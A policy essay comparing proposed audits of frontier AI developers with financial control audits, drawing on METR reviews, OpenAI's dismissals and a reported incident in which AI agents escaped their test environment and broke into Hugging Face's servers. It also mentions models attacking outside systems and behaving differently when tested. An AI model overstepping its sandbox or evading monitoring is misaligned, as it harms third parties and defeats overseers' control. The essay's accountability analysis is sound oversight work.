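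The verifier has its own reason to be careful, because the under secretary must revoke its license if models it verified lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer was at fault. In return, the verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Investors can sue an accounting firm on easier terms.

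The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area. Trahan's summary names the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's law as targets, so the Illinois audits would probably end if Congress passed the bill. The bill's effect on AB 1405 is less clear, because AB 1405 regulates auditors and the bill protects developers.

### Financial auditing as the template

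The comparison with public companies predates these schemes. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* after asking the public how to hold AI companies accountable. One option it listed was an annual assessment of a company's controls over AI risk, with an auditor's attestation, modeled on what public companies do. The accounting firm PwC was one of the commenters who urged the financial model. PwC sells audits and would gain a new market, though it also has long experience testing controls. A 2026 preprint is titled *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*.

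*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) likens a company's accounts to an AI developer's system cards, the documents it publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, test results and risks. It likens the company's internal controls to the developer's safety and security measures.

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 99.5 percent of dangerous requests. An auditor of the card would rerun the test and compare the results, while an auditor of the controls would check who chose the requests, whether anyone could delete the failures, and whether the version tested was the version released. As in accounting, one auditor could use much of the same evidence for both audits. The comparison with accounting is weaker in another respect, because accounts describe a year that has ended, while readers use a system card to predict how a model will behave with millions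 of future users.

The FRONTIER Act requires a document much like a system card for every new model and forbids knowingly false statements in it. The Act's annual auditor examines compliance with the framework but does not have to verify those documents. Company law developed in the opposite order, with auditors checking published accounts for about 70 years before they had to give an opinion on controls.

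Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies:

- At level 1, the auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the developer provides.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company's practices as well as its systems.
- At level 3, the auditor has enough time and access to check for itself most of what it would otherwise take on trust.
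- At level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

They suggest level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels need methods that do not yet fully exist. An ordinary control audit would not reach level 4, since the PCAOB accepts that collusion and management override can defeat it. The scale would be useful for the White House accord, under which a company that hired an auditor for two weeks and one that hired an auditor for a year could both truthfully say they had an external auditor.

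Accountants also have detailed rules about what correct accounts look like, but AI auditors have no equivalent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that researchers still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. This is one reason to begin with compliance audits. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran a test it promised to run, even if experts disagree about what the test proves.

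### Compliance reviews and internal auditors

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) discusses having an outsider assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to make developers more likely to comply and to reassure outsiders that they are complying. They also expect costs, security risks from giving outsiders access to secrets, and damage to the reputation of developers that do badly.

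They ask who should do the review, what information the reviewer should see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to do it. For each question they offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer, so a developer could start with a simple review and expand it later.

A yearly audit suits accounting because companies close their books once a year, but it suits AI development less well. A developer might release a model in February and its successor in June, and a review in December would come too late to affect either decision. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model, but large developers would have only the annual audit.

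The standard for judging compliance also needs care. The FRONTIER Act's annual auditor reports whether a developer has "substantially complied." A developer that promises a biological weapons test before every release but skips it for one release in ten has complied 90 percent of the time, yet few people would call that substantial compliance if the untested model was the most capable. Such failures are easy to detect when the framework is precise, but a framework that promises "appropriate testing" may be almost impossible to violate.

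Gomez and colleagues (2025) discuss internal audit, which corresponds to the second step of the accord. Internal auditors work for the company but do not run the controls they test. They have some advantages over outsiders, as the WorldCom case showed. They are there all year, so they can see a rushed release as it happens. The company also risks fewer leaks by showing them its secrets. But management can reassign or dismiss them, so it matters whom they report to. Under the accord, the board committee receives their reports.

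### An industry regulator modeled on FINRA

A rival plan would have the AI industry regulate itself through a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA, which is funded by member fees, writes rules for these firms, examines them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Like the PCAOB, it answers to the SEC, but it regulates companies rather than their auditors. Under the plan, the new body's examiners could replace auditors hired by each developer.

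According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries and change its rules faster than Congress can. It would also mean that developers don't each choose and pay their own examiner.

However, federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. The Super Intelligence Force cannot compel anyone to join an AI equivalent, because it has no statutory authority. An AI equivalent would also depend more on each member. No single broker is essential to FINRA, but if the accord's six signatories shared the costs equally, each departure would remove a sixth of the budget.

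### Safety statements in securities filings

One route that needs no new law is to use the disclosure controls and procedures that the SEC has required listed companies to maintain since 2002. These cover far more than the accounts. They must ensure that information the company has to disclose in its SEC reports reaches senior executives in time for them to decide what to publish. Every quarter, management, including the chief executive and chief financial officer, evaluates these controls and publishes its conclusion.

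These rules apply to Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. They now apply to Anthropic too, which listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A newly listed company can leave management's assessment of its financial controls out of its first annual report, but it has to evaluate its disclosure controls starting with its first quarterly or annual report.

An AI developer's filings contain statements about safety, especially in the section on risks to the business. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences," as Duball reports. If a listed developer writes in its annual report that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, its disclosure controls need a way for the safety team to tell the report's drafters about any model released untested. Without such a channel,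 the controls may be deficient even if the omission was innocent.

The SEC has punished a failure of this kind. In 2019 a journalist told First American Financial, a title insurance company, that a flaw in its software exposed more than 800 million document images, some containing Social Security numbers. The company issued a statement and filed it with the SEC, but the executives responsible for the statement did not know that the company's security staff had found the flaw about five months earlier and had not fixed it. In 2021 First American paid a penalty of about $488,000 for inadequate disclosure controls, a charge that did not require the SEC to prove that anyone had lied.

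The SEC took this approach further in 2023, when the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million, partly because it had no system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and deciding whether investors should know about them. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected that this theory would let the agency supervise how companies manage almost anything. By the SEC's reasoning, a listed AI developer might need a system for collecting reports of dangerous model behavior, though it probably would not if Peirce's view prevails at the agency.

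Investors can also sue over misleading statements. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened, and Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million. A developer whose models have already broken into other companies' systems would risk a similar lawsuit if it told investors only that such break-ins might occur.

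The control audit did not cover the inflated sales figure in Wells Fargo's account of its business, but disclosure controls would have. However, disclosure controls apply only to what a company has to tell investors in its SEC reports, so they normally don't cover a system card or a safety framework on its website. The standard for disclosure is what matters to investors, and a model could endanger other people without affecting the share price. No outside auditor has to give an opinion on disclosure controls either. Management evaluates them itself, as managers of small companies do for their financial controls under Section 404(a).

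## What early outside reviews of AI developers found

No AI developer has yet been through a mandatory audit of its safety controls. The direct evidence consists of a few reviews that developers agreed to, a serious incident at OpenAI, a dispute over three dismissals there, and the first year of a California law. Most of the reviews are by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models.

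### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports resemble management's assessment under Section 404(a), since the company examines itself and states a conclusion. METR has reviewed parts of several of them.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was a pilot that examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

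In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it points out, no company removed information important to the conclusions.

In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR wrote that the conclusion rested largely on non-public evidence and a survey of 16 employees. It criticized the survey's size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how inaccurately people answer such surveys. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had agreed, up to 13 percent of its staff could have disagreed, at 90 percent confidence, according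 to the formula auditors use for samples.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's next review, its largest, examined this speedup.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to measure how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement that the team also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. At 40 hours a week per person,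 that is about 1,100 hours of work, compared with the 8,000 hours that one company's auditors reportedly spent testing its controls in 2024.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

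METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not one of those causes.

### What the August risk report left out

During METR's review, Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026), in which it said that AI was making research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration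 factor of 1.97.

METR thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration of AI research, and that describing the factor as "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two." The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

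The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the warning threshold of 2. But the SEC tells accountants that a small misstatement can be material if it hides a missed target, and the same reasoning applies to a number just below a warning threshold. Anthropic also left its own doubts out of the public version.

METR compared management's public statement with the private one and found that the public one omitted something. This is the best evidence so far that an outside reviewer can find such omissions. Financial auditors have not had to give an opinion on management's assessment since 2007, but it may be worth requiring such an opinion for AI developers.

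The timing was worse than in accounting, because readers of Anthropic's August report had to wait until November for METR's view. An auditor's opinion appears in the same annual report as management's assessment, so the two sides usually settle a disagreement before investors read either.

### Redactions and independence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR listed what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that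 might slow research.

Investors also see little of a financial auditor's evidence, because the working papers are confidential. But the company cannot edit the auditor's opinion, and PCAOB inspectors can read the papers. No regulator can inspect METR's work in this way. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

The terms of access have changed quickly:

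| METR's review | What METR saw | What the public did not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full and redacted drafts of the risk report | Passages that Anthropic redacted from its report |
| May 2026, automated research | The risk report and some internal evidence | Much of the evidence behind the conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review |
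| November 2026, automated research | The private risk report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote the third of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The company asked only for minor changes, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require some redactions.

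Anthropic made no redactions to a review it could have vetoed and the most to the review with the deepest access. This is probably because reviewers who see more secrets write reports with more to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of a developer's openness.

Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A financial auditor would have had to decline to give an opinion or resign, but METR published its other findings and disclosed the dropped check. That served readers better, because nobody would have replaced METR if it had resigned.

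Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks many of its staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. One member of METR's November team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague review that person's work. Accountants' professional rules would have required removing the person from the audit until the job was no longer a possibility.

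METR is more financially independent than an accounting firm. It took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Its two reviews of automated research were also unwelcome to Anthropic, and the second appeared after Gyges wrote. But METR needs access as much as an accounting firm needs fees, and it concedes that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions.

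### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also reported in October 2026 that outsiders had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since widened its coverage. Earlier that month, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers had raised the question of how freely employees can talk to outside reviewers.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later, they denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

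OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

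OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers also fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell reviewers as little as possible.

Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley bans improperly influencing a financial auditor, but it would not cover these dismissals, because METR was not auditing OpenAI's accounts. A similar ban for AI audits might not cover them either. It would clearly apply to an executive who told staff to lie to METR, but an employee dismissed for talking to METR would have to show that the company meant to influence the review.

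The rules on access matter more here. Management has to give a financial auditor all the relevant records and access to staff, and the auditor has to keep the information confidential. The company's accountants therefore seldom have to wonder whether answering the auditor's questions breaks company policy. OpenAI, by contrast, decided what its staff could tell METR. Laws that guarantee auditors access would help employees as well as auditors, if they also protect employees who provide information.

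### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

METR was investigating an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026. While OpenAI was internally testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, the agents escaped the testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information for a task. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also broke into some of OpenAI's systems.

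In August, OpenAI published its account in a technical report and a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), the report describes two early signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity connected with the message board, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response.

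In September, the *New York Times* reported that the concerns had reached top executives. Months before the incident, two employees had warned by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that no further safeguards followed. They also said that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the daily security decisions, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

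After the June alert, people may not have followed an existing control. The security tool worked, and the people on call looked at what it found. If OpenAI's rules required them to stop a test after such an alert, the control failed in operation. If the rules left the decision to whoever was on duty, the control's design was weak. An auditor who checked only whether someone had answered the alert would have passed the control.

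The executives' reported answer is a bigger concern, because better alerts give little protection if management puts the release date first. In the COSO framework, management's priorities are part of the control environment, which also failed at Enron. But this account comes from unnamed employees, and hindsight makes any warning look clearer than it was. An investigator would want to know how many similar alerts and emails turned out to be harmless.

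Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked outside systems during testing.

### The first year of California's SB 53

All four companies had published safety policies by early 2025, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Written frameworks were not enough to prevent these incidents, but they may still be useful, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them.

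*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviews the first year after California passed the law. It describes the law as a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims. The developers' part is further along than the government's. Singer and colleagues still treat basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

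An auditor can do little with a vague framework, so detail matters most for audits. Anthropic's early warning threshold shows another weakness of self-written standards. The company set the threshold, listed an updated version among the policy changes in its August report, and judged for itself whether it had crossed the threshold. The update may have been an improvement, since knowledge of AI changes fast, but a public company cannot revise the definition of a material weakness in the year it might have one.

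The Carnegie report also shows how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### What a few chosen cases can show

Developers agreed to every review described here, so the reviews may make the industry look better than it is. If 40 of 100 developers had a serious hidden flaw, and those 40 were half as likely as the others to let reviewers in, reviewers would find the flaw at only a quarter of the developers they visited. Evidence from the Hugging Face incident has the opposite bias, because investigators and journalists looked closely at OpenAI only after something had gone wrong.

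The cases can still disprove general claims. The August risk report showed that a developer's public statement can omit something important from its private one. But the cases cannot establish how common such omissions are, or whether outside reviews make developers safer. OpenAI widened its monitoring after outsiders found gaps in it, but the Hugging Face incident had already given the company a strong reason to do so.

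Mandatory audits would reduce the bias from volunteering, but there would still be too few developers for good statistics. The best studies of Section 404 compared hundreds of companies on either side of a threshold, while only six developers have signed the White House accord. If each of the six had a 50 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year, three incidents would be expected. Audits that halved the risk would lower that number to 1.5, but even if audits had no effect, there would be a one-in-three chance of two incidents or fewer. For years, evidence on AI audits will have to come mainly from detailed accounts of single cases, which are less useful when developers redact the details.

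## Which strengths and weaknesses would carry over

Section 404 depends on arrangements outside the audit. Accountants already had detailed rules for correct accounts, audit firms had thousands of clients, and Congress created a body to inspect the auditors. The AI schemes of 2026 include a similar audit but only some of these arrangements.

| Condition | Financial reporting | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
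| Agreed definition of an error | Accounting rules and materiality | None yet |
| Direct check on the result | The auditor also audits the accounts | Good for known abilities, poor for rare or hidden behavior |
| Failures that become public | Hundreds of restatements a year | Disasters too rare to count, but lesser incidents do surface |
| Controls that operate often | Most of them | Access and monitoring, but not release decisions |
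| Auditors who can afford to lose a client | Large firms can | A handful of very large clients |
| Inspection of auditors | PCAOB | No working equivalent |
| Executives who certify personally | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Not in the White House accord |
| A subject that holds still | Accounts close once a year | Models change within months |

### What would count as a material weakness

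A financial auditor who finds that a company recorded repairs as equipment can look up the rule it broke and compare the amount with the company's profit. If an AI auditor finds that a model gave useful help to one in 200 testers who posed as hackers, no rule determines whether that is an error, and no unit like the dollar measures its size. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group, also says it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system.

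Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that international standards for audits of things other than accounts require criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The model is safe" doesn't meet these requirements. "Two people outside the product team approved the biological weapons test before release" comes much closer, but a list of such statements may be incomplete because it can omit a danger nobody has thought of.

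The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers report material weaknesses without defining the term. The accounting definition can be adapted. A material weakness in AI safety would be a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in a developer's controls that creates a reasonable possibility that they will fail to prevent, or catch in time, one of these events:

- An outsider steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
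- A model acts outside the limits its developer has set, for example by entering another company's computers.
- The developer releases a model, or uses it internally, without noticing or guarding against its ability to help someone cause mass harm.
- The developer tells the public or the government something about a model's safety that is false or omits an important fact.

These events count even if nobody is hurt, and a weakness can be material before any such event has happened. If OpenAI's rules let on-call staff decide whether to stop a test after the June 2026 alert, an auditor using this definition could have reported a material weakness weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A missing second approval for a minor speed improvement to a tested model would probably be only a significant deficiency.

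The definition also covers a developer that promises too little, such as one whose framework never mentions biological weapons even though its model might help someone build one.

Determined users regularly get around models' safeguards, so the chance of the third event is more than remote at every developer. If one opinion covered every event, all developers would fail and readers would learn nothing from the result. One answer is to require a separate opinion on each event. A developer might then pass on theft and fail on controlling its own agents, and readers could see a year later which problem it had repaired. Auditors would still have difficulty judging a "reasonable possibility," because they have seen very few AI developers, whereas accountants have seen thousands of companies and know roughly how often a given flaw leads to an error.

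### Checking the model as well as the controls

A financial auditor who misjudges a company's controls can still find errors in the accounts by checking them directly. But if nobody can check an AI model's behavior directly, the developer's controls are the only protection.

AI auditors have one advantage over accountants because they can run a model as often as their budget allows, while a sale happens only once. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 requests has a 37 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer. With 30,000 requests, all of which software can send and grade, the chance falls to 5 percent.

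But this works only if the test requests resemble real ones. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarizes OpenAI guidance that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget an evaluator gives it. An auditor who tests a model in a chat window learns little about what it can do as an agent with a week of computing time. Brown, whose firm sells AI audits, concedes that the profession has not settled how many outputs are enough for a sample, or what counts as a material error when outputs vary from run to run.

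Direct checks therefore work fairly well for known abilities and ordinary misuse, but auditors have to rely almost entirely on the control audit for rare behavior or behavior a model conceals. Bhaskar and colleagues found misstatements at small companies that had both a control audit and a financial statement audit, which is a reason not to rely on controls too readily.

### Failures that outsiders can count

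Outsiders can check auditors' work by looking at restatements, which are accounts that companies have had to reissue. About 3 percent of public companies a year have had to do this, or 90 a year among 3,000 companies. If better controls halved the rate, the count would drop to about 45. The chance of seeing so few if the rate had not changed is less than one in 100,000, so one year of data would be enough to notice the change.

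Disasters at AI developers are too rare to be a good test of the developers' controls. Suppose each of six developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year with poor controls and a 0.5 percent chance with good ones. Over ten years, or 60 company-years, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.99^60, or 55 percent, with poor controls and 0.995^60, or 74 percent, with good ones. After a decade without a disaster, someone who initially thought good and poor controls equally likely should be only 57 percent sure that the controls were good.

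Waiting longer would help little in telling good controls from poor ones. After 50 years, the chance of having had no disaster would be 5 percent with poor controls and 22 percent with good ones. A disaster in the first decade would not prove that the controls were poor, because the chance of at least one would be 26 percent even with good controls. Investigators would learn much more from the disaster's cause than from the fact that it happened.

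Lesser failures, however, are common enough to count. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several that became public between July and September 2026. For example, Google announced in September that its models had hacked three companies' systems in May without Google's knowledge. Suppose each of the six developers has five such incidents a year, or 30 in total. If the total fell to 15 under good controls, the chance of a drop that large happening by luck would be about one in 500.

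The incident count would be useful only if developers found and reported a steady share of their incidents. If a developer halved its incidents from 30 to 15 but improved its monitoring so that it noticed 80 percent of them instead of 40, it would still report 12. Similarly, accounting restatements rose just as control audits began. Incidents may also be a poor guide to disasters if different flaws cause the two. Even so, incidents are the closest thing AI has to restatements, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control over a model even if it did no harm.

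### Routine controls and rare decisions

Much of a developer's daily work suits ordinary audit sampling. Many times a week, staff request access to model weights, security tools raise alerts, and engineers start test runs. An auditor can sample access requests the same way as invoice approvals.

A sample of recorded alerts cannot reveal an incident that raised no alert, a problem accountants know from invoices that were never recorded. The auditor can instead stage incidents, for example by having an agent try something forbidden, and see whether the monitoring catches them. Outsiders who tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents found gaps, some of which they would probably have missed by reading old alerts.

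Release decisions are too rare to test by sampling. If a developer makes three a year, an auditor would need 15 years without a failure to conclude with 90 percent confidence that the approval process fails less than 5 percent of the time. The auditor therefore has to study each decision and judge whether the people who made it had good reasons.

To judge a developer's reasons for a decision, the auditor has to know what the developer knew at the time. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) supports the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. A memo explaining a release is much better evidence if someone wrote it before the release than if a lawyer wrote it after the auditor asked. Altamuro and Beatty found that banks' loan-loss estimates improved, which is some reason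 for optimism about auditing judgment.

### Few auditors and few clients

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000. The fees were less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue but mattered far more to its Houston office, and they were enough to put the firm's independence in doubt. An AI auditor that worked for three of the accord's six signatories could lose a third of its income if one of them left.

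Auditors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. A company that dislikes its auditor has few others to choose from, which protects the auditor a little. But a regulator might hesitate to bar a bad auditor because few others could replace it.

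The White House accord leaves the rules for assessments to the companies. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then give a favorable opinion on them. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids much of this in accounting. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favor accredited firms, but she describes the gap accurately.

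The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard for evaluators called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also thinks no such standard can remove the risk that an evaluator who writes a harsh report won't be invited back. Nonprofits that refuse fees avoid one conflict of interest but still face this risk, and Bak-Coleman adds that their donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

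A review can be useful even if the reviewer is not fully independent. According to CDT (2025), even a self-assessment creates documents that later overseers can use, and a reasonably disinterested reviewer can push a company to meet expectations. But CDT thinks that bringing the relevant risks to light requires impartial reviewers with no limits on what they examine or how they describe it. METR's review of Anthropic probably falls between the last two types, since METR was free to disagree but the company could redact METR's report and drop one of its planned checks.

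### An inspector for the auditors

PCAOB inspectors found that many control audits lacked enough evidence to support their conclusions, even though the audit firms had decades of experience. New AI auditors will probably do worse at first, and without inspections their inadequate audits would be hard to detect.

None of the 2026 schemes sets up routine inspections of AI audits. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the government could revoke a verifier's license and the Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether the audit industry remained independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation.

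Because there are so few AI developers, an inspector could review every major audit every year instead of a sample. This would make deficiency rates easier to interpret and leaked inspection lists worthless. Staffing would be difficult because the inspector would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers, and the developers pay the most.

In September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body like FINRA to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Such a body could test models directly, which a control audit does not do, but an inspector would still have to review the body's own work.

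### Executives who sign

The executives who signed the White House accord promised future conduct but, unlike chief executives under Sarbanes-Oxley, certified nothing about their controls.

Asking an executive to vouch for a system that nobody fully understands may seem unreasonable. Mugambi, a finance manager at the power equipment company GE Vernova, sees a broader accountability problem in companies that use AI: "Who owns the decision when no single person made it?" She argues that Sarbanes-Oxley assumes the person who made a decision can be identified and questioned, whereas with AI, judgments are hidden in training data and thresholds. Her argument applies especially to AI developers because they use AI heavily in their own work.

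But somebody still decides to release a model, and an executive could certify narrower facts: that the company ran every test its framework requires, that nobody overruled a failed test without telling the board, and that the executive has passed all serious warnings from staff to the auditor. Such a certificate costs almost nothing, and it would have required the OpenAI executives who reportedly received emailed warnings about poor monitoring to pass them on or sign a false statement.

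### Opinions that age quickly

By the time an opinion on a developer's controls as of December 31 is published in late February, the developer might have a newer model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Controls change more slowly than models. If the same people follow the same procedure for four releases, an auditor's opinion on that procedure is still useful for the fifth. In this respect, a control audit suits AI better than a one-time test of a model, which is out of date once the developer replaces that model.

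A control that works on one model can fail on a more capable one. For example, a testing environment that contains this year's agents may fail to contain next year's, even if its code is unchanged. Accounting controls have no parallel problem, because the transactions they cover do not grow more capable over time. An auditor of AI controls therefore has to determine how capable a model each control was designed to handle, and the audit opinion should lapse when the developer trains a model beyond that level.

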